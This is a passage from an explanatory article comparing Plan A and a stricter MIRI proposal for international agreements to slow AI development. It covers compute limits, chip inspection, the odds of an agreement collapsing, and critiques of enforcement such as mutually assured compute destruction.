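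The group expects the agreement to weaken over time, so it doesn't propose waiting much longer. *Introducing Plan A* cites the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A long delay would also give hidden projects time to finish. As chips and algorithms improved, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't search everywhere.

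Of these dangers, the group worries most about the agreement collapsing. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the group's modelling estimated a 10 per cent chance, roughly, that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or badly weaken by then. If the risk of collapse or serious weakening were spread evenly over ten years, it would be about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the agreement would have a 25 per cent chance of lasting twenty years and a 12 or 13 per cent chance of lasting thirty. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if something like Plan A happens.

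*Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the group, says that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had already automated much of the research. A cheat could then hide systems that wouldn't need many more years of work to reach superintelligence. Starting earlier would reduce this risk, but governments will probably be less willing to agree before AI has frightened them.

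China might not want an agreement. The scenario assumes that China will fear falling permanently behind, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, so its leaders may not feel that they are losing. It also objects that the plan has no rules for settling disputes. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a training method, their leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until one gives way. One of the scenario's writers replied that the group might add a better procedure, and that whichever side was behind would have more reason to want an agreement.

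### The agreement MIRI researchers propose

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a stricter proposal in November 2025. They would halt progress towards superintelligence until alignment research had a years-long record of success, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only those two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years.

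The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 500 times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the banned level. A hidden site with 10,000 would take less than three days, so the limit depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

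Scher and colleagues would also ban much research into better algorithms, a step they recognise is controversial, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a permitted training run could produce a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025 in less than six years. A single invention could shorten that time without warning. But the ban would be hard to enforce, since developers have made many useful discoveries with fewer than 16 chips. The coalition would have to rely on interviews, spies and whistleblowers, as well as chip counts.

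The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against countries that broke the rules, and could then disrupt their AI projects directly. Existing AI models could stay in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for any of this doesn't exist yet, so they also set out smaller steps that could lead up to it.

The two proposals differ on how to use the time. Plan A's case for letting AI reach human level is that such AI could help with alignment and that no agreement is likely to last for decades. The MIRI researchers don't trust such systems to do that work and would rather stop before anyone builds them. If Plan A's 50 per cent chance of collapse in a decade also applied to the MIRI agreement, a halt would be unlikely to last several decades. But a treaty that had lasted ten years might be sturdier than a new one, and countries that never built human-level AI would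 have less to fight over.

### If the slow-down breaks down

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make a later intelligence explosion much more dangerous. The plan holds back software but lets developers keep adding chips, so the world's stock of chips would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

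A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't shorten every step, because researchers sometimes have to wait for one result before trying the next idea. The last column of the table covers the case where more chips can't speed up a tenth of the work.

| Deal breaks down in | Chips compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 | Length if a tenth of the work can't go faster |
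|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 7 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 5 weeks |

Five weeks is still very little time for a government to discover a violation, agree on what it means and stop it. In the inequality, the extra chips reduce D for anyone who breaks the agreement, so inspectors would have to reduce S and R even further. A cheat could also use all the published algorithms that governments had banned. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

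Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. American data centres would be in a place within easy reach of China, such as Mongolia, and their chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on messages from the US. If either country started a secret intelligence explosion, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the chips.

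Forethought doubts that this would work. Discovering a violation could take days, and by then the cheat might have copied its best models elsewhere or sent troops to guard the data centres. The victim might also decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that keeps each side from firing in a nuclear stand-off would here discourage the punishment, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. Under the plan, China would have about half as many chips as the United States by 2040, but only about a tenth as many if both sides lost everything except old chips in storage. Both countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace the data centres, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

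It would also be hard to agree on whether a violation had happened. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can show a missile is on its way, but experts might argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI than its rival's might use an alleged violation as an excuse to order the destruction. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems order it without human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

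Governments could instead stop the growth in chips and let software improve slowly, which would avoid the stockpile. But software improvements leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards letting software improve first, because governments could add chips later if needed, whereas nobody would want to destroy a vast stock of valuable data centres.

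The MIRI agreement would leave a smaller stockpile of chips, since few people would need new ones for training. But it would let existing data centres keep running today's models, and the proposal acknowledges that a country could use them to break out of the agreement quickly. Dismantling those chips and the factories that make them might add ten years or more to any such attempt. The proposal doesn't ask for this because it aims to preserve the benefits of current AI, and it says strong inspections and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.
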